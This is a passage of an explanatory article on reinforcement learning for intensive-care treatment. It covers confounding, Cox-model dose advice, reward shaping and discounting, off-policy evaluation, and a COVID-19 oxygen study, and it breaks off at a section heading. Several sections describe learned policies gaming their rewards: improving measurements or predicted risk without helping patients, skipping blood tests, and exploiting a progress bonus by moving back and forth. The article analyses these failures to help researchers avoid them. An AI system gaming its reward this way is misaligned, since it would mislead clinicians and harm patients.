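Riachi and colleagues describe a simulation by Oberst and Sontag that shows how a hidden cause affects both training and evaluation. Oberst and Sontag built a simple sepsis simulator with four vital signs, simulated 1,000 patients treated under a nearly optimal policy, and hid blood sugar and diabetes from the learning program. The new policy looked excellent when evaluated on these patients' records but did badly when run in the simulator. In one case it stopped treating a patient whose visible signs were normal but whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

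Adding more predictors can also introduce errors if, as Van Geloven and colleagues point out, those predictors are consequences of the treatment. A model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million English adults gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably because it also included lung disease. Smoking does much of its harm by causing lung disease, so comparing people with the same lung disease hides that harm. An oxygen model can fail the same way if it includes the patient's average saturation over the whole stay. Extra oxygen helps partly by raising saturation, so the model would attribute that benefit to saturation and little of it to the oxygen flow. Using the saturation just before each dose avoids this problem, but four-hour averages also include readings taken after the dose.

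### One extreme dose for every patient

Even with complete records, a Cox model can give absurd advice about doses. Suppose an analyst enters oxygen flow a as one more predictor, with weight θ, beside the patient's characteristics x:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx + θa)

To choose between flows a₁ and a₂ for a given patient, divide one hazard by the other:

h₀(t) exp(βx + θa₁) / [ h₀(t) exp(βx + θa₂) ] = exp(θ(a₁ − a₂))

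The baseline hazard and the patient's characteristics cancel, so the lowest available flow is best for every patient if θ is positive, and the highest is best if θ is negative. A hazard that is lower at all times also means a higher chance of survival to any date, so the best flow is the same whether the analyst measures survival at 7 days or 90.

The output can still look personal, because the predicted risks differ between patients even though the advice is the same. With θ = 0.05 per litre, a cut from 12 litres to 2 multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.5), or 0.61. This lowers a predicted risk of death of 60% to 43%, and one of 10% to 6%.

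Randomised data would not fix this problem. If a trial randomly assigned flows between 0 and 15 litres to patients whose best flow was 5, most would get too much oxygen, so the fitted θ would be positive and the model would recommend giving none.

Analysts can add terms to the model, but it takes two kinds to solve the problem. With a curved term, θ₁a + θ₂a², the hazard can have a minimum at a moderate dose, −θ₁/(2θ₂), though it is the same dose for everyone. With an interaction, (θ + δx)a, the slope differs between patients, yet each of them still gets either the lowest dose or the highest. Only a model with both terms can give a moderate dose that depends on the patient:

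a* = −(θ₁ + δx) / (2θ₂), if θ₂ is positive

An ordinary Cox model gives every patient the same advice, so Schrod and colleagues left it out of their comparison and fitted a separate Cox model to each treatment group. In their first simulation, about 64% of patients benefited from the treatment, so uniform advice would have been wrong for at least a third. But separate models need many deaths in every group. Peng and colleagues had 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and 1,880 patients who died, an average of about 75 deaths per combination even if every patient had received only one combination.

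The extreme-dose result holds exactly for a single decision. In reinforcement learning, the policy's choice of dose also depends on how the dose affects later measurements. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the Cox hazard, it contains the term −θa, which is the same penalty per litre at every step for every patient. A policy trained on that reward will choose a moderate flow only where the improvement in later states outweighs the penalty.

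### What a series of falling risks adds up to

Peng and colleagues rewarded each fall in the predicted risk of death. Write p₀ for the predicted risk at the start of a stay and p₁, p₂ and so on for the risks at later steps. Without discounting, the rewards add up to:

(p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + … + (p_{T−1} − p_T) = p₀ − p_T

If the predicted risk goes from 30% to 40%, then 20%, then 10%, the rewards are −0.10, +0.20 and +0.10, which add up to 0.20. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is the first risk minus the last. The same happens with log-odds. Since p₀ is predicted before any treatment, a policy can maximise the total only by minimising the predicted risk at the last measurement.

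Rewarding falls in predicted risk gives the policy a second goal, which can compete with survival. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues added such a reward to a terminal reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. Ignoring discounting, one more survivor per hundred patients raises the average return by 0.02, while cutting the last predicted risk by three percentage points raises it by 0.03. A policy could therefore earn a higher return by improving patients' final measurements, even if one more patient per hundred died.

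Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, for example minus the predicted risk of death. Their theorem concerns an extra reward of this form:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. Any other reward added for moving between states can change the best policy in some problems, and a designer can rule that out only by knowing more about the transitions between states and the original reward.

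Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the sum for a stay of T steps. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign from the step that leads into the state and a minus sign from the step that leaves it, and both times with the same power of γ. What remains is:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Treatment cannot affect Φ(s₀), but it can affect which state the stay ends in. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better, but with shaping the first earns 1,000γ and the second only 100 + 10γ, so the program picks the wrong ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a stay ends, by discharge or by death. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) under every policy.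 Shaping now subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action available in state s, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the actions keep their order.

Peng and colleagues used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, and still discounted the rewards by 0.99 per step. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) shows what this does:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

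The part in brackets is the safe form. The rest adds (1 − γ) times the potential to the reward at every step. When the potential is minus the predicted risk, this is a small penalty for each step the patient spends at high predicted risk. At a risk of 30% and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.003 per step.

Even this small penalty can change which treatment gets the higher reward. In a 72-hour stay with hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a patient might start at a predicted risk of 30%. Treatment A lowers the risk to 10% in the first hour, but it returns to 30% in the last. Treatment B has no effect until the last hour, when the risk falls to 20%. Without discounting, the total reward is 0 for A and 0.10 for B. With discounting, A's initial gain of 0.20 has full weight and its later loss of 0.20 has a weight of 0.49, so its total is 0.10, while B's is only 0.05. The discounted reward is therefore higher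 for A, even though its effect is temporary and the patient ends the stay at a higher predicted risk than with B.

Correcting the formula would not have fixed the design of Peng and colleagues, because they gave no reward for survival itself. With the safe form alone and a potential of zero at the end, every policy would have had the same return and the program would have learned nothing. Their actual reward could rank policies only by the last predicted risk and the leftover penalty. The theorem guarantees that adding the safe form to a reward that already defines the goal, such as a terminal reward, does not change the best policy, even if the risk model is poor. Confounded records may still make that policy wrong.

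The guarantee also doesn't cover how well a program learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained software agents to cross a small grid, one version of which had a line of deadly lava. In the lava grid, a potential based on the length of the open path to the goal sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance also satisfied the theorem, but it had no clear benefit and more than doubled lava deaths early in training. Offline learning harms no patients during training, but a risk model that steers the program the wrong way could similarly waste a limited set of records.

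They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress and ignored setbacks, and none of the 20 agents trained on it learned the task. An agent can collect that bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth. The clinical equivalent would be a reward for every rise in blood pressure with no penalty for falls, which a policy could maximise by making the pressure swing up and down. The glucocorticoid study's capped rewards have a milder form of this defect.

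### Better measurements without a better patient

Using predicted risk as a reward assumes that a treatment that improves the measurements also improves the patient's chances. Low blood pressure in sepsis is partly a sign of how severe the infection is and partly a danger in itself. A vasopressor raises the pressure within minutes but does not treat the infection. Suppose that, in a risk model fitted to past patients, the log-odds of death are 0.3 lower for every 10 points of additional blood pressure. A policy that raises the dose until the pressure climbs from 55 to 65 then earns a reward of 0.3, even if the drug is cutting off blood flow to the gut. Similarly, oxygen raises the saturation reading whatever is happening in the lungs.

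Clinicians deal with this by reading a measurement together with the treatment behind it. A blood pressure of 65 on a large dose of noradrenaline is a worse sign than 65 on none. An analyst can copy them by including the dose in the risk model, but then confounding by indication returns, the reward penalises the drug, and the policy may withhold treatment that works. If the analyst leaves the dose out, the policy is rewarded for improving the blood pressure reading even when the patient is no better off. The analyst needs to know how much of the link between blood pressure and survival persists when a drug produces the pressure, and cannot learn this from prediction alone.

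A policy that chooses tests as well as treatments could exploit the records more directly. Riachi and colleagues warn that it might avoid blood tests because they could show that an infection is worsening. The pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows how this could happen. The dataset coded an unmeasured blood urea level as 0, and the model predicted a lower risk for patients with that code, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well. A policy rewarded for lowering that predicted risk could do so by not ordering the test.

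A drug that improves a patient's measurements without preventing death does not increase a terminal reward, which depends on whether the patient survives. This is the best argument for keeping recorded deaths in the reward, even though they provide little information about individual decisions.

### Deaths that count for less because they come later

Suppose the reward is −1 for death and 0 for survival, with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. A death after 72 hours then has a weight of 0.99⁷², or 0.485, about half that of an immediate death. If treatment A kills 6 patients in 100 immediately and treatment B kills 10 in 100 after 72 hours, their average returns are −0.06 and −0.0485. The program selects B because its return is higher, even though B kills four more patients in every 100.

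A reward for survival also introduces a distortion, because going home late counts for less than going home early. An outcome on day 3 has a weight of 0.485, and one on day 10 has a weight of 0.09. Suppose the terminal reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. If treatment C sends 60 of 100 patients home on day 3 and the other 40 die that day, its average return is (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.485 = 0.097. If treatment D sends all 100 home on day 10, its average return is 0.090. The program therefore selects C, even though 40% of patients die under C.

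Riachi and colleagues remark that a discount factor of 0.99 penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones. This is a reasonable point for the four-hour steps common in sepsis research, because a death 72 hours away is only 18 steps ahead and still has a weight of 0.83.

Some discounting is defensible because the further a death lies from a decision, the more other decisions have contributed to it, and discounting keeps some of that noise out of the estimates. Researchers can get most of this benefit with less distortion. Nanayakkara used a factor of 0.999 per hour for his terminal-reward network, which gives a death at 72 hours a weight of 0.93. As Grześ notes, a factor of 1 is also mathematically sound when every episode has a limited number of steps, as hospital stays do. Nanayakkara's other solution replaces the discount factor with each step's survival probability. This removes the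 arbitrary preference for early events, but the values are then only as accurate as the hazard model.

### Predictions that depend on past care

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to Caruana and colleagues, one program learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Their risk would have been much higher if they had been treated at home.

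Neural networks had been the most accurate method, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that assigns a weight to each predictor. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients because anyone could read its weights and correct them. Both methods had learned the same false lesson about asthma, and nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

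Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible but still readable model, in which each predictor has its own curve, to 14,199 of the patients. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared, with an area under the curve of 0.857, but it too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can delete or redraw the asthma term, which is a good defence against errors the expert recognises. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, but the researchers only suspected the same cause. Deleting the asthma term also leaves the true risk without intensive care unknown, because hardly any patients with asthma went without it.

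Van Geloven and colleagues call such predictions risks "under current care". A low risk may mean that the patient is in little danger, or that the usual treatment is very effective. The difference is critical when researchers use a survival model to evaluate a new policy. If the policy withdraws intensive care from patients with asthma, a model that predicts death from their characteristics alone will still predict a low risk, and the policy will appear to save resources without causing more deaths.

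Past care can also make a patient's prospects look worse than they are. Imagine 100 patients with a severe brain injury, 30 of whom would survive with full treatment. Doctors consider such injuries hopeless and withdraw life support from 80 of the patients, who all die. Of the 20 who continue treatment, 6 survive. Recorded mortality is therefore 94%, but it would have been 70% if all 100 had received full treatment. A model trained on these records will predict 94% mortality, which is accurate for this hospital. If doctors then rely on that prediction to withdraw life support from all such patients, mortality will rise to 100% and seem to confirm it.

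*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proved that good accuracy can hide this kind of harm. In the simplest case, a treatment helps two groups of patients, and doctors give it to everyone until a model leads them to treat only the group with the better predicted survival. The other group then does worse, which widens the gap between the groups, so the model's area under the curve stays the same or rises. The paper's example is radiotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest expected survival, so a hospital that reserves treatment for those with the best prospects would exclude them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

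They also proved that if a model's predicted risks match the observed death rates both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed the outcomes, so a useful model should make some of its own predictions wrong. Their proofs cover one yes-or-no treatment and a hospital that had previously treated everyone alike. Real practice is more varied, but the argument does not depend on extreme numbers.

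Withdrawal of life support also distorts comparisons between doses, in the opposite direction to confounding by indication. When doctors stop a vasopressor and the patient dies within hours, the records link a dose of zero with death, which makes the drug look protective. In Nanayakkara's data, clinicians gave vasopressors less often as death approached, and he repeats an earlier suggestion that families had asked to end extraordinary measures. His terminal-reward network recommended vasopressors more often then, as this bias would cause it to. His survival-based policy recommended them less often, as the clinicians had, and he could not explain why.

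Leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn does not solve the problem. Doctors often withdraw support because a treatment has failed, so dropping these patients removes that treatment's failures from the data and makes it look better than it is. A policy's designer needs to predict what would happen under each available treatment, including full treatment for patients who did not get it. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend building models for that purpose from the outset with causal inference methods, which depend on the same assumptions about unrecorded causes. Ordinary prediction methods can answer such questions only with data from randomised trials, and most trials are too small and too selective to provide answers for individual patients.

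### What survival on a fixed date leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of survival can lead to a treatment that patients would not choose. Suppose that under treatment A, 80 patients in 100 are alive at 90 days, but 40 of them need lifelong nursing care. Under treatment B, 79 are alive and 10 of them need it. A terminal reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death gives A an average return of 0.60 and B 0.58, so the program chooses A. This reward also counts a death on day 91 as a success, and it gives no weight to pain or fear during the stay unless they affect survival.

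Designers can add a score for survival with severe disability. If death counts as −1, severe disability as 0 and recovery as +1, A has a return of 0.20 and B has 0.48. If the other two scores stay the same, A has the higher return only when severe disability scores above 0.93, almost as much as recovery. The choice between other treatments would be closer, and patients disagree about how much life with severe disability is worth. Hospital databases also seldom record how survivors fare after discharge, so a researcher may know when a patient died but not whether she could walk or live alone before then.

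Riachi and colleagues describe two ways to avoid fixing such scores in advance. In one, the program keeps a separate Q-value for each goal and discards only actions that are worse than another action on every goal, leaving the clinician to choose among the rest. Cheng and colleagues used a version of this for ordering blood tests. In the other, the program infers the relative importance of the goals from clinicians' past decisions. Yu and colleagues tried this for sedation and for taking patients off the ventilator, with seven weights for vital signs, hours on the ventilator and failed attempts to remove the tube. The policy trained on the inferred weights matched clinicians' sedative doses 54.2% of the time, and a policy trained on equal weights matched them 53.5% of the time. The two sets of weights were very different, so the clinicians' choices gave little evidence of which goals they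 valued most.

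## Scoring a policy from past patients' records

Researchers usually use past patients' records to estimate how many lives a policy would save, rather than treating patients with it. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a tube-feeding policy on the records of more than 11,000 intensive care patients and, without using it to feed anyone, estimated that it would cut mortality from 22.8% to 18.8%.

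Such estimates have two stages. Researchers first estimate the policy's average return from records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way, which is called off-policy evaluation. They then convert that return into a death rate, using the relation between returns and deaths among past patients, as Raghu and colleagues did with their curve. In a study of blood sugar targets in sepsis, described by Liu and colleagues, Weng and colleagues used simulation for the first stage. They counted how often patients moved from one condition to another after each treatment, then generated artificial stays under their policy. They estimated a 90-day mortality of 24.7%, against 31% among the real patients. Liu and colleagues caution that mortality in simulated stays may not match what real patients would experience under the policy.

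A little arithmetic can expose an impossible estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied sepsis patients with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 four-hour steps. If a share m of the patients die, the average return is roughly:

0.95¹³ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

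This comes to 30 at the observed mortality of 21%, and would be 51 if no patients died. Yet evaluating the learned policy on a model of patients built from the records gave an estimate of about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to shrink by nearly half.

### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling needs no simulated patients. It gives more weight to past patients whose treatment the policy would have been likely to choose, and less to the others. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy picks treatment a in state s, and b(a | s) the probability that clinicians did. A patient's weight is the product of the ratios over her stay:

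w = π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/b(a₂ | s₂) × …

The estimated return of the policy is the average of w × G over all N patients, where G is each patient's recorded return.

Suppose 100 similar patients each need one decision. Clinicians gave 30 of them high oxygen flow, and 6 died. They gave the other 70 low flow, and 21 died. A policy that picks high flow with probability 0.9 would give it to 90 of the 100. Each high-flow patient therefore gets a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each low-flow patient a weight of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. The estimated number of deaths under the policy is 6 × 3 + 21 × 1/7 = 21, compared with the 27 that occurred. This estimate is right if the patients are similar. Researchers have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities of choosing each treatment from the records, so if clinicians chose high flow for a reason that the records omit, the weights are wrong.

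Long stays can also make the estimate depend on a single patient. If the same two probabilities apply at ten successive steps, a patient whose treatment matches the policy's preferred choice every time has a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. About 35% of patients treated under the policy would follow that path, but only one in 169,000 of the clinicians' patients would. Most databases would contain no such patient, and if one did, that patient's survival or death would largely determine the estimate.

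When Gottesman and colleagues tried plain importance sampling on their sepsis data, some estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of patients:

estimated return = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The result always falls between the worst and best recorded returns. It has some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. Researchers still use this version. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) used it as one of three measures on MIMIC-IV.

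### How few patients decide the result

Dividing by the sum of the weights hides the shortage of matching patients without curing it. In a group of 1,000 where one patient has a weight of 59,049 and the rest have a weight of 1, that one patient carries 98% of the total. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of patients:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

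With equal weights it equals the number of patients. In this example it is 1.03.

If a policy always recommends a single treatment at each step, one disagreement with the clinicians makes a patient's weight zero. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had any weight under the learned policy. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action left only 167 patients with non-zero weights. Both counts overstate how much usable data there is, since they treat all patients with non-zero weights as equally informative.

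In the same data, one version of weighted importance sampling made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appear to outperform both the learned policy and the clinicians. This was misleading because the only patients with any weight were those who had received neither treatment throughout their stay, and most of them had never been very ill.

Researchers often soften a policy to keep more patients in the estimate, for example by letting it take its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action otherwise. The estimate then applies to the softened policy, which chooses a different action from the original at least once in about a tenth of ten-step stays. Softening barely increases the effective sample size if clinicians often disagreed with the policy.

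Recent policies have done no better. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy in which a language model proposes doses resembling those of clinicians and a separately trained Q-function chooses among them. On 500 test patients, the policy's effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. Even an ordinary neural network trained just to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences between its probabilities and the clinicians' estimated behaviour multiplied over the stay.

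The length of a time step matters for the same reason. A three-day stay contains 18 four-hour steps or 72 one-hour steps, and each step adds another ratio to the product. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) reports the effective sample size beside its weighted estimates. It also tests policies with four step lengths on records divided into steps of each length. This makes the comparison fairer, but an hourly policy is hard to test on four-hour records because they don't show the patient's condition at the second, third and fourth hours. The researcher can work out only the policy's first choice in each four-hour window.

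### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation uses all the recorded steps, including those from patients whose care differed from the policy's advice. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure for a finished policy and a set of records kept aside for evaluation:

1. Start with all Q-values at zero.
2. For every recorded step, add the observed reward to the discounted Q-value of the treatment that the policy would choose in the next state.
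3. Fit a statistical model that predicts these sums from the state and the treatment given.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new Q-values, once for each time step the evaluation should cover.
5. For each patient's first recorded state, take the Q-value of the policy's choice, and average these values over all patients.

Fitted Q-iteration, which trains a policy, differs in step 2. It adds the highest Q-value in the next state, so it uses the same numbers to choose a treatment and to estimate its value. In the earlier oxygen example, the chance of survival was seven in ten at any flow, but all three patients who got 10 litres happened to live. With rewards of +1 and −1, the trained policy's Q-value for 10 litres is therefore 1, while the true value is 0.4. If three other patients in the evaluation records got 10 litres, their average return could be too high or too low, but fitted Q-evaluation's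 estimate would average 0.4 over many such sets of records. If nobody in those records got 10 litres, fitted Q-evaluation also has to extrapolate.

Tang and Wiens tested how well each method ranks policies, using a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator in which they could calculate every policy's true return. They trained 96 policies by varying network size and training length, evaluated them on 10,000 simulated patients, and repeated the experiment ten times. They measured each method's ranking by rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the policies in the right order and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

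| Method | How it scores a policy | Rank correlation with true returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Fits new Q-values for the finished policy | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | Reweights recorded stays | 0.74 |
| Simulation from a fitted model | Runs the policy on artificial patients | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust estimation | Corrects fitted Q-values with importance weights | 0.64 |
| The policy's own Q-values | Reads off the values from training | Below 0.3 |

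The poor result for a policy's own Q-values matters because many studies have used them to score policies, as they require no extra work. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that, in a Korean stroke registry, these Q-values overstated gains by a factor of 5 to 131 relative to fitted Q-evaluation.

In theory, doubly robust estimation is accurate if either its weights or its Q-values are right. In the simulator, it ranked policies worse than either the weights or the Q-values did alone, and its top choice sometimes fell more than 0.5 short of the best policy's true return. Without discounting, a shortfall of 0.5 equals 25 extra deaths per 100 patients. Fitted Q-evaluation is slow because each policy needs its own series of fits. Tang and Wiens found that they could cut the 96 policies to 24 with weighted importance sampling, then rank those with fitted Q-evaluation,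 and choose equally well or better.

A method can rank policies well without estimating their returns correctly. The fitted simulation model gave nearly all policies a score close to zero and still ranked them moderately well. The test was also easier than using real intensive care records, because the simulated doctors picked treatments at random, so every treatment had been tried on every kind of patient, and the records had no gaps or measurement errors. When Tang and Wiens switched to records from nearly optimal doctors, who experimented less, the methods chose slightly worse policies.

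Pei and colleagues applied two estimation methods to the same real patients and got very different results. Their reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 15.2% of the test patients died. For the network that imitated clinicians, fitted Q-evaluation gave a return of 0.583 and doubly robust estimation gave −0.481. Using the formula above, adjusted for their discounting and average stay, these correspond to mortality of about 18% and 76%. When a Q-function chose among eight of that network's proposals, the estimates were 0.711 and 0.880, or mortality of about 11% and 2%. The doubly robust estimate for another policy was 1.136, although no return can exceed 1. Fitted Q-evaluation was clearly more believable here, but lowering mortality to 11% would still be a remarkable improvement, and Pei and colleagues warn against reading their values as changes in mortality.

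Their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. For the imitating network, the interval from fitted Q-evaluation ran only from 0.570 to 0.597. Pei and colleagues calculated it by resampling patients without refitting the Q-function, so it leaves out any error in the fit. Methods for better intervals are still in development. *PERRY* (2025), for instance, proposes two ways to calculate them when researchers supplement real records with synthetic ones.

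### Comparing patients whose care matched the advice

Agreement analysis is simpler than either method. A researcher calculates the difference between the dose each patient got and the dose the policy recommends, then plots mortality against that difference. If the plot is U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero, the researcher may conclude that patients do best when doctors follow the policy. Raghu and colleagues published such plots for fluids and vasopressors. Prasad and colleagues, whose study is also in Liu and colleagues' review, similarly found that patients needed their breathing tubes put back less often when the timing of tube removal agreed with the policy.

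Gottesman and colleagues drew the curves for their learned policy and found the expected U shape. The curves for a policy that gave random doses and one that gave no treatment had the same shape, and for vasopressors the three policies' curves were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy always advises a dose of zero, so the difference between the dose given and the dose advised equals the dose given. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality is lowest at zero difference even though the advice is terrible. The learned policy's curve looked similar because of how Gottesman and colleagues grouped the doses. They used one group for no treatment and four groups that each held a quarter of the non-zero doses. Since most doses were small and a few were very large, the typical doses in three of those four groups were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless the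 policy recommended the highest group, its advice was almost indistinguishable from giving nothing. Equal-width groups would avoid this, but most of them would contain very few severely ill patients. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such plots and asking expert clinicians to examine the policy.

Tan and colleagues included a random policy as a control in their feeding study. Patients whose feeding departed further from the learned policy died more often, while departure from the random policy was unrelated to mortality. This is better than reporting the result for the learned policy alone, but a random policy is easy to beat. A more informative control would be a rule that recommends the same ordinary amount of food for everyone. If the sickest patients tolerate less food, patients who departed from that rule could also have higher mortality.

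### Staying close to current practice

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give readers of these studies three questions to ask in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. The first is whether the program had all the information that influenced the clinicians' decisions. Their 2018 paper shows how much the program's use of that information also matters. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments.

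They also ask how many patients the evaluation really used, and whether the policy would behave as intended on new patients. In the 2018 study, a program that could control only ventilation put patients on ventilators noticeably more often than clinicians did. The difference disappeared when the program could also give fluids and vasopressors, apparently because it had been using the ventilator for any patient who needed more care.

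Their main practical advice is to inspect the importance weights and to evaluate policies that stay close to what clinicians already do. They expect records to be more useful for refining existing treatment than for discovering new treatment. Results from Pei and colleagues' imitating network suggest that, over a long stay, even a policy that closely resembles clinicians' decisions may not be scored reliably, at least by methods that multiply weights.

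Using records from 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until the weights were reasonably even. In their comparison of neural-network policies, this kept the effective sample size at 97 or more, out of about 190 patients in each test group. Choosing among the network's proposals by Q-value then brought no clear benefit. Compared with omitting that step, the estimated return was 0.024 lower under fitted Q-evaluation and 0.010 higher under the doubly robust method, whose interval included zero. The blending may not be the only reason, because this test covered only vasopressors and used a network trained on American patients. Still, a policy kept close enough to current practice to be evaluated reliably has less room to improve on it.

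Researchers have not agreed on a standard for scoring policies. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) found that evaluation in healthcare was largely inconsistent between studies and called for a shared benchmark.

### Errors that more patients would not correct

Larger databases would raise effective sample sizes, but they can't supply information that the records omit. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, doctors treat a random half of each group, and the published records omit severity. In the records, 65% of treated patients and 55% of untreated patients survive. A new policy would treat only the severely ill. If treatment raises survival among the severely ill from 40% to 60% and leaves the mildly ill at 70%, 65% of patients would survive under the policy. If treatment instead raises survival among the mildly ill from 70% to 90% and leaves the severely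 ill at 40%, 55% would. Both possibilities produce identical records, however many patients there are.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) proved in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that, for single decisions, records that merge different patient histories can determine a policy's value in every case only if each treatment's importance ratio is the same across the merged histories. In this example, the ratio for treatment is 1/0.5 = 2 for the severely ill and 0 for the mildly ill, so the condition is not met. The doctors here chose treatments at random, so the problem can arise even without confounding by indication.

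Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and any simulation that adds up rewards share a more basic limit, which is that they estimate the return as the researcher has defined it. In the earlier example of discounting, treatment C had a higher return than treatment D, although 40% of patients died under C and none under D. A perfect evaluation with unlimited patients would still rank C first. Tang and Wiens's correlations can't reveal this kind of fault in the reward, because both the estimates and the true returns were based on the same reward.

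Converting the return into a death rate can make the fault harder to see. Tan and colleagues rewarded survival and gave smaller rewards for keeping blood sugar, phosphate and sodium near the middle of their normal ranges. A policy that improved only these measurements would have a higher return, and a curve relating past patients' returns to their deaths would convert that into a lower estimated death rate. Agreement analysis uses recorded deaths directly, but it can't separate the effect of the advice from the severity of the illness.

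Researchers can avoid part of this problem by scoring the evaluation records on recorded deaths, without discounting, instead of on the training reward. The result is then an estimate of survival, though it still depends on adequate records and enough patients whose treatment matched the policy. Researchers can also use a survival model to evaluate a policy, as was done with a Cox model for an oxygen policy in COVID-19, but the estimated number of lives saved then depends on whether the model predicts the effects of treatment correctly.

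## The COVID-19 oxygen study and its Cox model

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning assisted oxygen therapy for COVID-19 patients under intensive care*, trained a policy for oxygen therapy on recorded outcomes. They used a Cox model only afterwards, to estimate how many patients would die within seven days if doctors followed the policy. The estimate was 5.37%, compared with 7.94% under the doctors' choices, or about 26 fewer deaths per thousand patients. The policy would also have lowered the average oxygen flow by 1.28 litres a minute, at a time when several regions were short of medical oxygen.

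### Training on recorded outcomes

The records covered 1,372 COVID-19 patients who received oxygen at four New York University hospitals between March 2020 and January 2021. The stated entry criteria required oxygen treatment in hospital but did not require admission to intensive care. The study included only patients aged 50 or older because younger patients' records were less complete. The included patients' average age was about 70, 35% were women and half had diabetes.

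The state combined demographics, diagnoses, 36 laboratory tests and six vital signs, and the action was any flow from 0 to 60 litres a minute. A program cannot list every action in a continuous range and pick the one with the highest Q-value, so Zheng and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that trains two neural networks together. The critic estimates the Q-value of a given flow in a given state, and the actor takes a state and outputs one flow. In each round, the program updates the critic with the Bellman equation, using the actor's output as the next treatment. It then adjusts the actor to output flows with higher estimated Q-values. Slowly updated copies of both networks supply the next-state values, which keeps the critic's training targets from shifting too quickly.

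An actor trained this way can learn to recommend flows that the critic overrates because few patients received them. As a safeguard, Zheng and colleagues monitored the average squared difference between recommended and actual flows, and stopped training once it had not improved for 500 rounds. This limits how far the policy departs from practice on average, but the policy can still recommend a flow that no doctor gave to a similar patient.

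Zheng and colleagues used the terminal reward from Raghu and colleagues, +15 for leaving hospital alive and −15 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99. They call the outcome seven-day survival in one place and death in hospital in another. If they used deaths in hospital, a patient who died on day 12 would earn a reward of −15 in training but count as a survivor in the seven-day evaluation.

The researchers filled gaps in the records by drawing a straight line between neighbouring measurements, which puts later information into earlier states. Suppose a patient's arterial oxygen pressure is 60 mmHg at 8:00, a nurse raises the oxygen flow at 10:00, and the pressure is 100 at noon. The interpolated value at 10:00 is 80, so the nurse appears to have raised the flow for a patient who was doing fairly well. A program at the bedside at 10:00 would have only the 8:00 reading of 60.

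### The estimated gain

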